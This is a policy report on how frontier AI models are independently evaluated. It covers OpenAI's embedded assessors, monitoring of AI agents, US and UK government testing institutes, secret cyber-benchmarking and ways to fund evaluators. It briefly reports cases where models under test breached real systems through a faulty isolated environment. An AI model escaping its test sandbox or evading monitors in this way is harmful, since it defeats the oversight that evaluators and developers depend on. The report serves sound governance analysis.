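| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, using models' internal signals | None reported | None reported | Findings published as work proceeds, but mainly intended for OpenAI's researchers | thezvi |

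METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. But OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed published rules on interviews. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

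Suppose an engineer told Apollo that staff had ignored a monitor's warnings. Apollo could look for the warnings in the records OpenAI had given it, or ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If Apollo could not verify the account either way, readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but perhaps not what. This arrangement is still better than the summer project's, under which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

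Goodfire's project is the least like an independent assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and much of its work looks like what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though the possibility of a future sale could still give it a reason to please OpenAI.

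### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees point out what an outsider is missing. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Balesni recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more.

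Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects directly checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although he considers the assessors credible and the work worthwhile.

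OpenAI replied that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is a reasonable defence of a first pilot, and OpenAI's agreements go further than ordinary pre-release testing, but the reply doesn't answer the complaint about Altman's promise. An employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues, for six weeks, would not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord, which the programme plausibly satisfies, but according to Mowshowitz it did not mention the September pledge.

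### How the agreements compare with GovAI's proposals

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish and whom they can alert. They recommend that evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment well and monitoring in part. None of the four projects focuses on security controls, a gap that the summer's break-ins made especially important.

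The GovAI paper recommends giving evaluators the same access to information as employees who do similar work. It says a developer should refuse a request only for a specific reason, and should tell the evaluator what that reason is. Apollo's terms give OpenAI broad grounds for refusal, and the list of approved staff makes refusal the default.

GovAI's researchers want evaluators to be present continuously and to carry out extra investigations after serious incidents. Six weeks or four months may be enough to examine one training run or set of tests. But OpenAI could change its models and monitors soon after the assessors leave, and their findings would then describe a system it no longer uses. OpenAI also largely chooses the timing. An evaluator with a right to visit unannounced could check whether the company behaves differently when it doesn't expect to be observed.

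Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control and free to say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Apollo's terms come close to this. Transluce's are much weaker for internal-only models, which the public has no other way to learn about.

The last of the seven questions is about escalation. The GovAI paper recommends taking serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for oversight, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which restrict where an assessor may work afterwards. A dispute procedure helps most if someone outside the team under review makes the final decision.

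Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let the developer withdraw before findings are published, to reassure companies worried about their reputations. Such a clause would threaten the evaluator's independence. If developers used it after bad reviews, the public would see mainly the good ones. At a minimum, the evaluator would need the right to announce that the developer had withdrawn.

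More access won't help if evaluators cannot turn it into reliable findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators obtained many transcripts but had too few people to read them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said their AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

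Apollo Research supports the opposite arrangement, in which outsiders see sensitive evidence and publish only their conclusion. It argues that this can make a developer's claims more credible without exposing the developer's secrets. Readers then have to trust the assessor's judgment instead of checking the evidence, so the assessor's independence matters even more. Apollo sells this kind of expertise and would benefit if the practice spread.

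### What an embedded test of hacking ability would add

OpenAI's first four assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None measures how well a model can hack, even though OpenAI's September principles listed cyber capability among the areas for outside assessment. UK AISI and other cyber testers are therefore in much the same position as before.

An embedded cyber tester could first confirm which model they were testing. At Anthropic, for example, a tester with access to company records could have checked whether UK AISI's first Mythos Preview checkpoint matched the version sent to Project Glasswing's members, and could have asked whether a stronger model existed.

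The company's unpublished attempts would be just as useful. Suppose a model can break into a hardened target 5% of the time. An outsider who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures. If the company has made 40 comparable attempts, there is about an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. An embedded tester who could read the full log would probably discover an ability that their own test had missed, as long as the company had recorded every attempt.

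Knowing how a system works can also help testers find attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's experts understand its architecture before they attacked the released product. (By this account, CAISI's team, not OpenAI's engineers, at first thought the two flaws behind the agent hijacking were useless.) CAISI was testing a product's security, but testers measuring a model's hacking ability could use similar knowledge to build a better scaffold or notice when a score looks too low.

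Embedded testers could also examine the safety of the tests. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI also had a case where a supposedly isolated Irregular environment could reach the internet, and Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault. The column recommends that every evaluation leave a record of its configuration, so a customer can later find out which runs a fault affected. An assessor on site could compare that record with the actual network before a test began and see whether the company's monitors worked.

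Moving the whole test onto the developer's systems would mean rebuilding the simulated networks there, and could expose the evaluator's private tasks. Partly because of this risk of exposure, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators need privacy from developers too.

Dividing the work would avoid much of this. UK AISI could keep its ranges on its own servers and run the model through a remote connection, as it does now. A separate assessor inside the company would verify the checkpoint, inspect the developer's own cyber results and confirm that no hidden safeguard had weakened the model. That assessor would need enough hacking expertise to recognise a poor test, but none of OpenAI's first four partners specialises in offensive cyber work as Irregular does.

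The two teams would also need permission to compare findings, which a strict confidentiality agreement could prevent. Even if the developer kept its detailed results secret, the agreement could guarantee the embedded assessor's right to say publicly whether those results contradicted the outside test.

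## Can a government institute be the neutral tester?

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so neither needs fees from the companies whose models it tests. But the politicians who provide the money can replace an institute's leaders and decide what it publishes. In 2026 the Trump administration did both at CAISI, while UK AISI published detailed results on several American models.

### Money, staff and powers

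CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. The two figures for CAISI differ mainly because of a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology projects. IFP, a Washington think tank, says the loan covered 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million to each year. The 2026 financial year ended on 30 September, so $10 million is the better figure for CAISI at the end of the year.

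AISI gives its own funding as £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026. The British government's 2025 spending plans gave UK AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That money is part of an AI programme that Highways Magazine says runs for four years from 2026–27, so it comes to £60 million a year if spread evenly.

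| CAISI's annual budget | UK AISI's annual budget | UK budget as a multiple of CAISI's |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, without the loan | £66 million (about $89 million) | 8.9 |
| $10 million, without the loan | £60 million (about $81 million) | About 8 |
| $15 million, with the loan | £66 million (about $89 million) | 5.9 |

These multiples are a rough guide to how much testing each institute can do. UK AISI's budget also pays for research on subjects such as alignment and AI's influence on people's opinions, but the institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

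CAISI's budget is small for the work. At public prices, the computing for the year of range tests costed earlier would use 12% to 31% of its regular budget, excluding the cost of building networks and reading transcripts. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The larger estimate is close to UK AISI's budget, but IFP based its estimates partly on UK AISI's staffing, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation.

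The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI may grow. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 financial year, but in November the Associated Press still reported its allocation as $10 million. Britain's October Budget promised UK AISI another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify over what period. If UK AISI received the money evenly over three years, its annual budget would rise to about £106 million, or 14 times CAISI's regular budget.

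UK AISI and CAISI have both had to recruit some of their expertise from the companies they test. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI and now advises the prime minister on AI as well. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, but CAISI's people are well regarded.

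Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or act on a finding, and the standards CAISI helps write are voluntary. The Associated Press contrasts CAISI with the US road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

### CAISI's changes in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, replaced him. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that at about the same time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science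 office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

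CAISI has continued to publish some evaluations, although the Associated Press and Transformer both describe it as having stopped publishing. On 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Within a week, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and NIST later estimated how far GLM-5.3 lagged behind American models.

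All three models are Chinese. CAISI's reports used American models for comparison, but the pause seems to have mainly affected reports on new American ones. Anyone relying on the centre's publications after June would have learned much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American models.

That imbalance fits the centre's official mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks testing "adversary" systems, opposing unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. Lutnick had already recast the centre in 2025, saying it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to the Commerce Department. An institute with this mission can still measure Chinese models accurately, and UK AISI put its name to the Kimi K3 results. The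 mission gives more reason to worry about which models CAISI reports on than about the accuracy of its results.

CAISI also had little say in the government's most forceful action against a developer, the June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its staff seem to have tested the restricted technology days before Anthropic took the models offline. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's results have stayed inside the government, so outsiders can't tell whether they supported the restrictions, contradicted them or had no bearing on them.

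Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the part of the department that oversees CAISI, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Three people had led the centre since April.

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CAISI's name soon changed to match. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

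Eight days later, Reuters cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the change was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. If both accounts are right, the centre's senior staff now report partly to one of the men who had told it to stop publishing.

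### A classified test and an unpublished framework

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

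The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that description, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role in designing the process, but doesn't list the department among those to consult on individual models.

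The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the moment trusted partners receive a model, although news reports often describe them as the period before its release. For Mythos Preview, the government's testing period would have fallen before Anthropic gave the model to Project Glasswing's members on 7 April. The 30 days are also a maximum, and American testers would need almost all of them to match the 20 business days in the EU's code.

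An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. CIO Dive reports that Trump scrapped a previous version because it "could have been a blocker" to innovation. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives practical reasons for companies to take part anyway, such as a say in who the trusted partners are and better relations with security agencies. The restrictions on Anthropic ten days after the order may have given companies another reason.

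Officials finished the framework by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they briefed companies on it three days later, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before then. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of these discussions. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the administration to publish the framework.

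The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that day that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman did say his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive".

The order requires much less secrecy than this. It makes the benchmarking process classified but allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not require a secret framework or require CAISI to stop publishing; officials made those decisions separately.

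### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Cyber tests need some secrecy because publishing a task spoils it for testing later models, and publishing one built on an unpatched flaw would also give attackers a way into real systems. Even a result published without the task can help attackers. If a report showed that one model was unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of router, criminals would know which model's logins were worth stealing.

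The NSA also has knowledge it can't share with a public tester, possibly including unpublished flaws that a private evaluator would have to buy. It can test a model against those flaws only if the test stays classified. Companies may reveal more about an unreleased model to an agency that is used to keeping secrets, and the order includes a promise to protect their confidential information.

Some defenders of CAISI's move towards the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about prominence. People with access to the president made the decision on Anthropic's models, and CAISI's technical findings apparently had little effect from inside the Commerce Department. Advisers closer to the president might be more likely to be heard, but they would also find it harder to tell him something he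 didn't want to hear.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find mistakes. The public knows about the router error in UK AISI's Zero Energy range because the institute published its results. A classified range could have a similar fault that only its builders or colleagues with clearance could notice.

Chance can cause errors too. Suppose the NSA designated any model that succeeded in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would meet that standard about 37% of the time, so two rounds of the same test would give different results almost half the time. An outside statistician could point this out if the agency published its threshold and number of attempts, neither of which would help an attacker.

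If a test is secret, outsiders also can't compare their own results with it. A hospital can't use a classified score to find out how much better this year's models are at hacking, and an independent evaluator can't use one to check a new test against an established one. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, argues that the federal government should set benchmarks that let customers choose AI security tools on verifiable performance, and that officials should restrict models "transparently and consistently".

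Secrecy also makes fair decisions look suspicious. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* warns that people may suspect political motives behind either an approval or a refusal. Anthropic's case shows how easily such suspicion can arise. Within a few months, the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk, removed a CAISI director who had worked there and restricted its newest models. Each step may have had a sound security reason, but without a public standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions were based on security or politics.

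The critics quoted by the Associated Press have related concerns. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating model safety as a national security issue pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators.

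In October, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the force was studying how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He did not explain how the public would learn the results.

Criticism has also come from Trump's own party. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and praised its expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd also believed that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.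 The order clearly lets the director decide which models count as covered, but it is less clear about who decides when to share assessments.

Budd's compromise is sensible because most of the reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks, the working attacks and any result that exposes an unpatched flaw, at least until someone fixes the flaw. They do much less to justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the number of attempts or the names of the companies that took part. The Homeland Security Newswire article makes a similar distinction.

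### Britain's published tests

GPT-6 Astra went through government tests in the United States and Britain. The public has only Altman's remark that the American review was productive, but it has success counts, times, costs and a list of the missing defences from the British tests on Zero Energy. The British results came out on 1 December, more than two months after the model's release, so they couldn't help anyone deciding in September whether to use it.

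UK AISI also published facts that reflected badly on its own forecasts. It admitted that the pace of progress had surprised it and that the models had solved the range "the first time we used it", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Intelligence officers were involved in this work too. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the network's design and later based public advice on the results, and UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer. Britain has therefore combined secret expertise with public results, which weakens the argument that the NSA's involvement would require keeping results secret. But the comparison is limited because Zero Energy was a simulated network. If the British government also tests models on secret flaws in real software, it probably keeps those tests secret,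 as the NSA would.

Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that UK AISI had more influence on those releases. However, CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form, and OpenAI credited it with finding two in 2025.

Despite its large budget, UK AISI still gets models through what it calls "close collaborations with AI companies", and it could not get Mythos 5.1 before release. It also helps those companies make safety decisions, which gives it knowledge that a more distant tester would lack. But if it helps repair a safeguard and later tests it, it is partly assessing its own work.

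UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no separate board to protect it from the minister. There is no public sign that ministers have blocked a report, but the government has interests of its own. The day before the Zero Energy results appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. Alarming test results strengthen the case for one. The timing may be a coincidence and doesn't affect the experiment's success rates, but a government that wants an agreement has less reason to hold back alarming findings than one that sees safety rules as a threat to innovation.

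The Treasury also wants good relations with the companies. Its plans include up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. The credits do not go to UK AISI, but they give the government another reason to avoid a quarrel with two of the companies its institute tests.

### Company pressure and political pressure

A publicly funded institute doesn't need AI companies' fees, but it still needs their permission to test their models, and it also depends on politicians. In 2026, the need for permission limited UK AISI more than politics did, while politics was the greater limit on CAISI.

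A larger budget would not have solved either problem. With $84 million a year, CAISI could have tested more models on harder ranges, but Cairncross could still have told it to keep the results private. A rule about who decides on publication, set before anyone knew the results, would have helped. An institute could, for example, commit to publishing its success rates and methods within a fixed time, and let security officials remove only specific details. A minister could still overrule it, but would have to do so openly.

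Political pressure is harder to correct for than commercial pressure because its direction varies. A company that influences a test of its own model almost always wants a reassuring result (Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview are a partial exception), so readers know which way to be sceptical. Politicians may want a reassuring result about a national champion, a damaging one about a foreign rival or a company they dislike, or an alarming one that helps them pass a law. The same institute can face all these pressures in a single year.

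Having two public testers under different governments offers some protection against one government withholding results. If the US government had kept the Kimi K3 results secret, UK AISI could still have published its own. The protection is strongest for open-weight models, which both institutes can test without anyone's permission. It is much weaker for closed American models, because UK AISI's access depended on US politics after the White House reportedly asked in September that American authorities test new models first.

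## Who could pay for evaluation without influencing it?

Even when a model is free to download, somebody has to pay for testing it. A year of range tests on new models could cost more than $1 million in computing alone. Private evaluators get most of their money from philanthropists and AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list several alternatives but don't recommend any, because there is little evidence about how well each would work.

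### Fees and free use from developers

Developers are the obvious customers for tests, since they need the results before a release and can afford to pay. Customers of Irregular, the firm behind the FrontierCyber suite, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2025 Irregular claimed millions of dollars in annual revenue, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*.

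*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that an evaluator that depends on such fees could produce favourable assessments to keep its customers. Arthur Andersen is a well-known example from accounting. According to Tech Policy Press, it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

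There is no public evidence that Irregular has done anything similar, but its handling of the summer's break-ins suggests how paying clients can affect what the public learns. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July the firm told four developers that their models had breached real systems because of the same fault in its tests. On 7 August, a reporter asked whether any companies were affected besides those already publicly known. Irregular's spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Google was the last of the four to disclose its case, in September. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, as many contractors do, but the public had to wait for each client to disclose its own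 incident.

An evaluator can reduce one customer's power over it by finding others, so that each supplies a smaller share of its income. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, alongside work for the British government, METR and an investment fund. Readers of Epoch's review of Mythos should still know about the Anthropic pilot.

Developers also give evaluators free use of their models, which can be worth a lot. METR (2026) reports that a thief stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it. At the median costs on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, that sum would pay for roughly 1,400 to 3,600 runs. METR was slow to notice the theft partly because it wasn't paying for the credits.

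A developer can end free use of its models whenever it likes. METR relies on free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would disrupt much more than one test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the organisation's need for strong working relationships with companies affected the project's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit", so readers might never learn that a company using this option had taken part.

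### Donors and investors

METR accepts free tokens but no money from AI companies, and relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals. Its founder once said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

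This policy costs METR money that it could use. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that METR could put to good use about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in total. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and its founder wrote that fundraising limited its hiring as pay at those companies soared.

Donors also influence which risks get attention. METR's three lines of work reflect its central concern that people could lose control of AI systems. A philanthropist who wanted regular tests of hacking ability would probably have to support a different organisation or persuade METR to expand. Philanthropists may also own shares in AI companies, a conflict that a rule about employees' gifts would not cover.

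Venture capital can supply much larger sums. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, more than five times what METR sought for 2026. Investors valued the firm at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. A year later, it was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*.

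Investors expect growth, and much of Irregular's growth comes from the developers whose models it tests. Sequoia Capital, one of Irregular's main investors, praises its "unprecedented access" to AI companies in *Partnering with Irregular*. If an evaluator's value depends largely on access, it has a lot to lose by offending those companies. Investors may also own part of the company being tested. Thrive, for example, led a large OpenAI funding round in 2024.

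Investors don't seem to have punished Irregular for the faulty test environments. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the bad publicity had done no damage, and the proposed valuation is more than triple the previous one. The deal was not final in September, but these terms suggest investors care more about demand from developers than about how safely a firm runs its tests.

### Public money

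Taxpayers can pay for a government institute, or for outsiders through contracts and grants. Thurnherr and colleagues compare these routes. An institute that builds its own tests is independent of companies and can use classified information, but this approach is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop. Grants let outsiders try experimental methods but give officials less control over quality.

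Some private evaluators already combine public money with other income. METR lists UK AISI among its funders and has a small contract with the European AI Office. That gives it some protection if one government changes its priorities, as the United States did with CAISI.

Company money can also enter public funds. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, had £27 million available in February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's contribution is less worrying for general research than it would be for tests of its own models. If one developer supplied the same share of a public evaluation fund and then withdrew, officials would have to find a fifth of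 the budget elsewhere.

### A common fund for the industry

Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. The leading AI companies would supply most of the money, and philanthropists could add to it. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

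An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer could not hire a lenient one or withhold payment from a critical one. To qualify, evaluators would need a record of skilled testing and good security. They could assess a company only for a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

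The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money. It already supports some outside work. Its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). That total covers almost three years and is close to what the proposal would collect from its smallest contributor in one year. If all six Forum members paid within the proposed range, the fund would receive about $57 million to $300 million a year.

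The formula may be hard to apply fairly. A company that rents computing power usually records the cost as an operating expense, so it might pay much less than a rival that builds its own data centres. Companies could also argue about how much of a data centre serves general-purpose AI.

A common fund would reduce any single developer's influence over an evaluator. If six companies contributed equally and one left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator with only one client could lose all of it. But the companies also share an interest in cheap, predictable tests that rarely delay a release. They might also welcome harsh tests of rivals that don't contribute, including Chinese developers whose open-weight models the fund could test without permission.

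The Forum's testimony shows why it shouldn't choose the evaluators. Meserole told Congress that the latest models' hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend. He cited a software-engineering benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 93%, compared with a forecast of 87%. In a review published the same month, Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at building exploits. Meserole may have been right about the broader trend, but a fund controlled by the Forum would be paying evaluators to test a claim the Forum had already made to lawmakers.

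The fund would remove much of the conflict between an evaluator and its client, but the evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole. Independent administration would help only if the companies could not replace the administrators or stop paying after an unwelcome report. Binding contributions for several years would reduce the risk that companies stop paying.

### Levies, buyers and insurers

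A government could make the contributions compulsory. US public companies already pay mandatory fees towards the body that oversees their auditors. At the proposed rate of 0.05%, a levy on $168 billion of capital spending would raise the $84 million a year that IFP estimates CAISI needs. The $168 billion is less than twice the annual capital spending of the largest company in Koivula and Tlaie's range.

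A levy would stop companies from withdrawing their money in protest. However, legislators would have to pass it and could later reduce the rate or divert the proceeds. Companies would lobby over who had to pay. If ministers also chose the evaluators, the evaluators would face political pressure instead of commercial pressure.

The organisations that use AI could pay instead. A bank or hospital wants to know how dangerous a model is and gains nothing from a flattering score. But once someone publishes a result, competitors can read it without paying, so each organisation has a reason to let others fund the test or to keep its own results private. A single organisation would also struggle to get access to a model before release or with its safeguards off.

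Insurers have a stronger reason to pay for accurate tests, because underestimating a risk can cost them money. Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the country's TÜV inspection bodies.

The boiler owners could lose their own property in an explosion, but a developer whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital may lose little unless the law makes it liable. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability rules to accompany insurance. They also recognise that AI risks are harder to insure, because one failure could harm people around the world. According to Brundage and colleagues, insurers have asked governments to settle whether policies can exclude AI risks. Insurers that exclude these risks would have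 little reason to pay for tests that might prevent the losses.

### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

The best experimental evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state regulator in 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

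Under the existing system, each plant hired a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

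The researchers left 240 plants under this system and randomly selected the other 233 for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

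Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent checks found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants.

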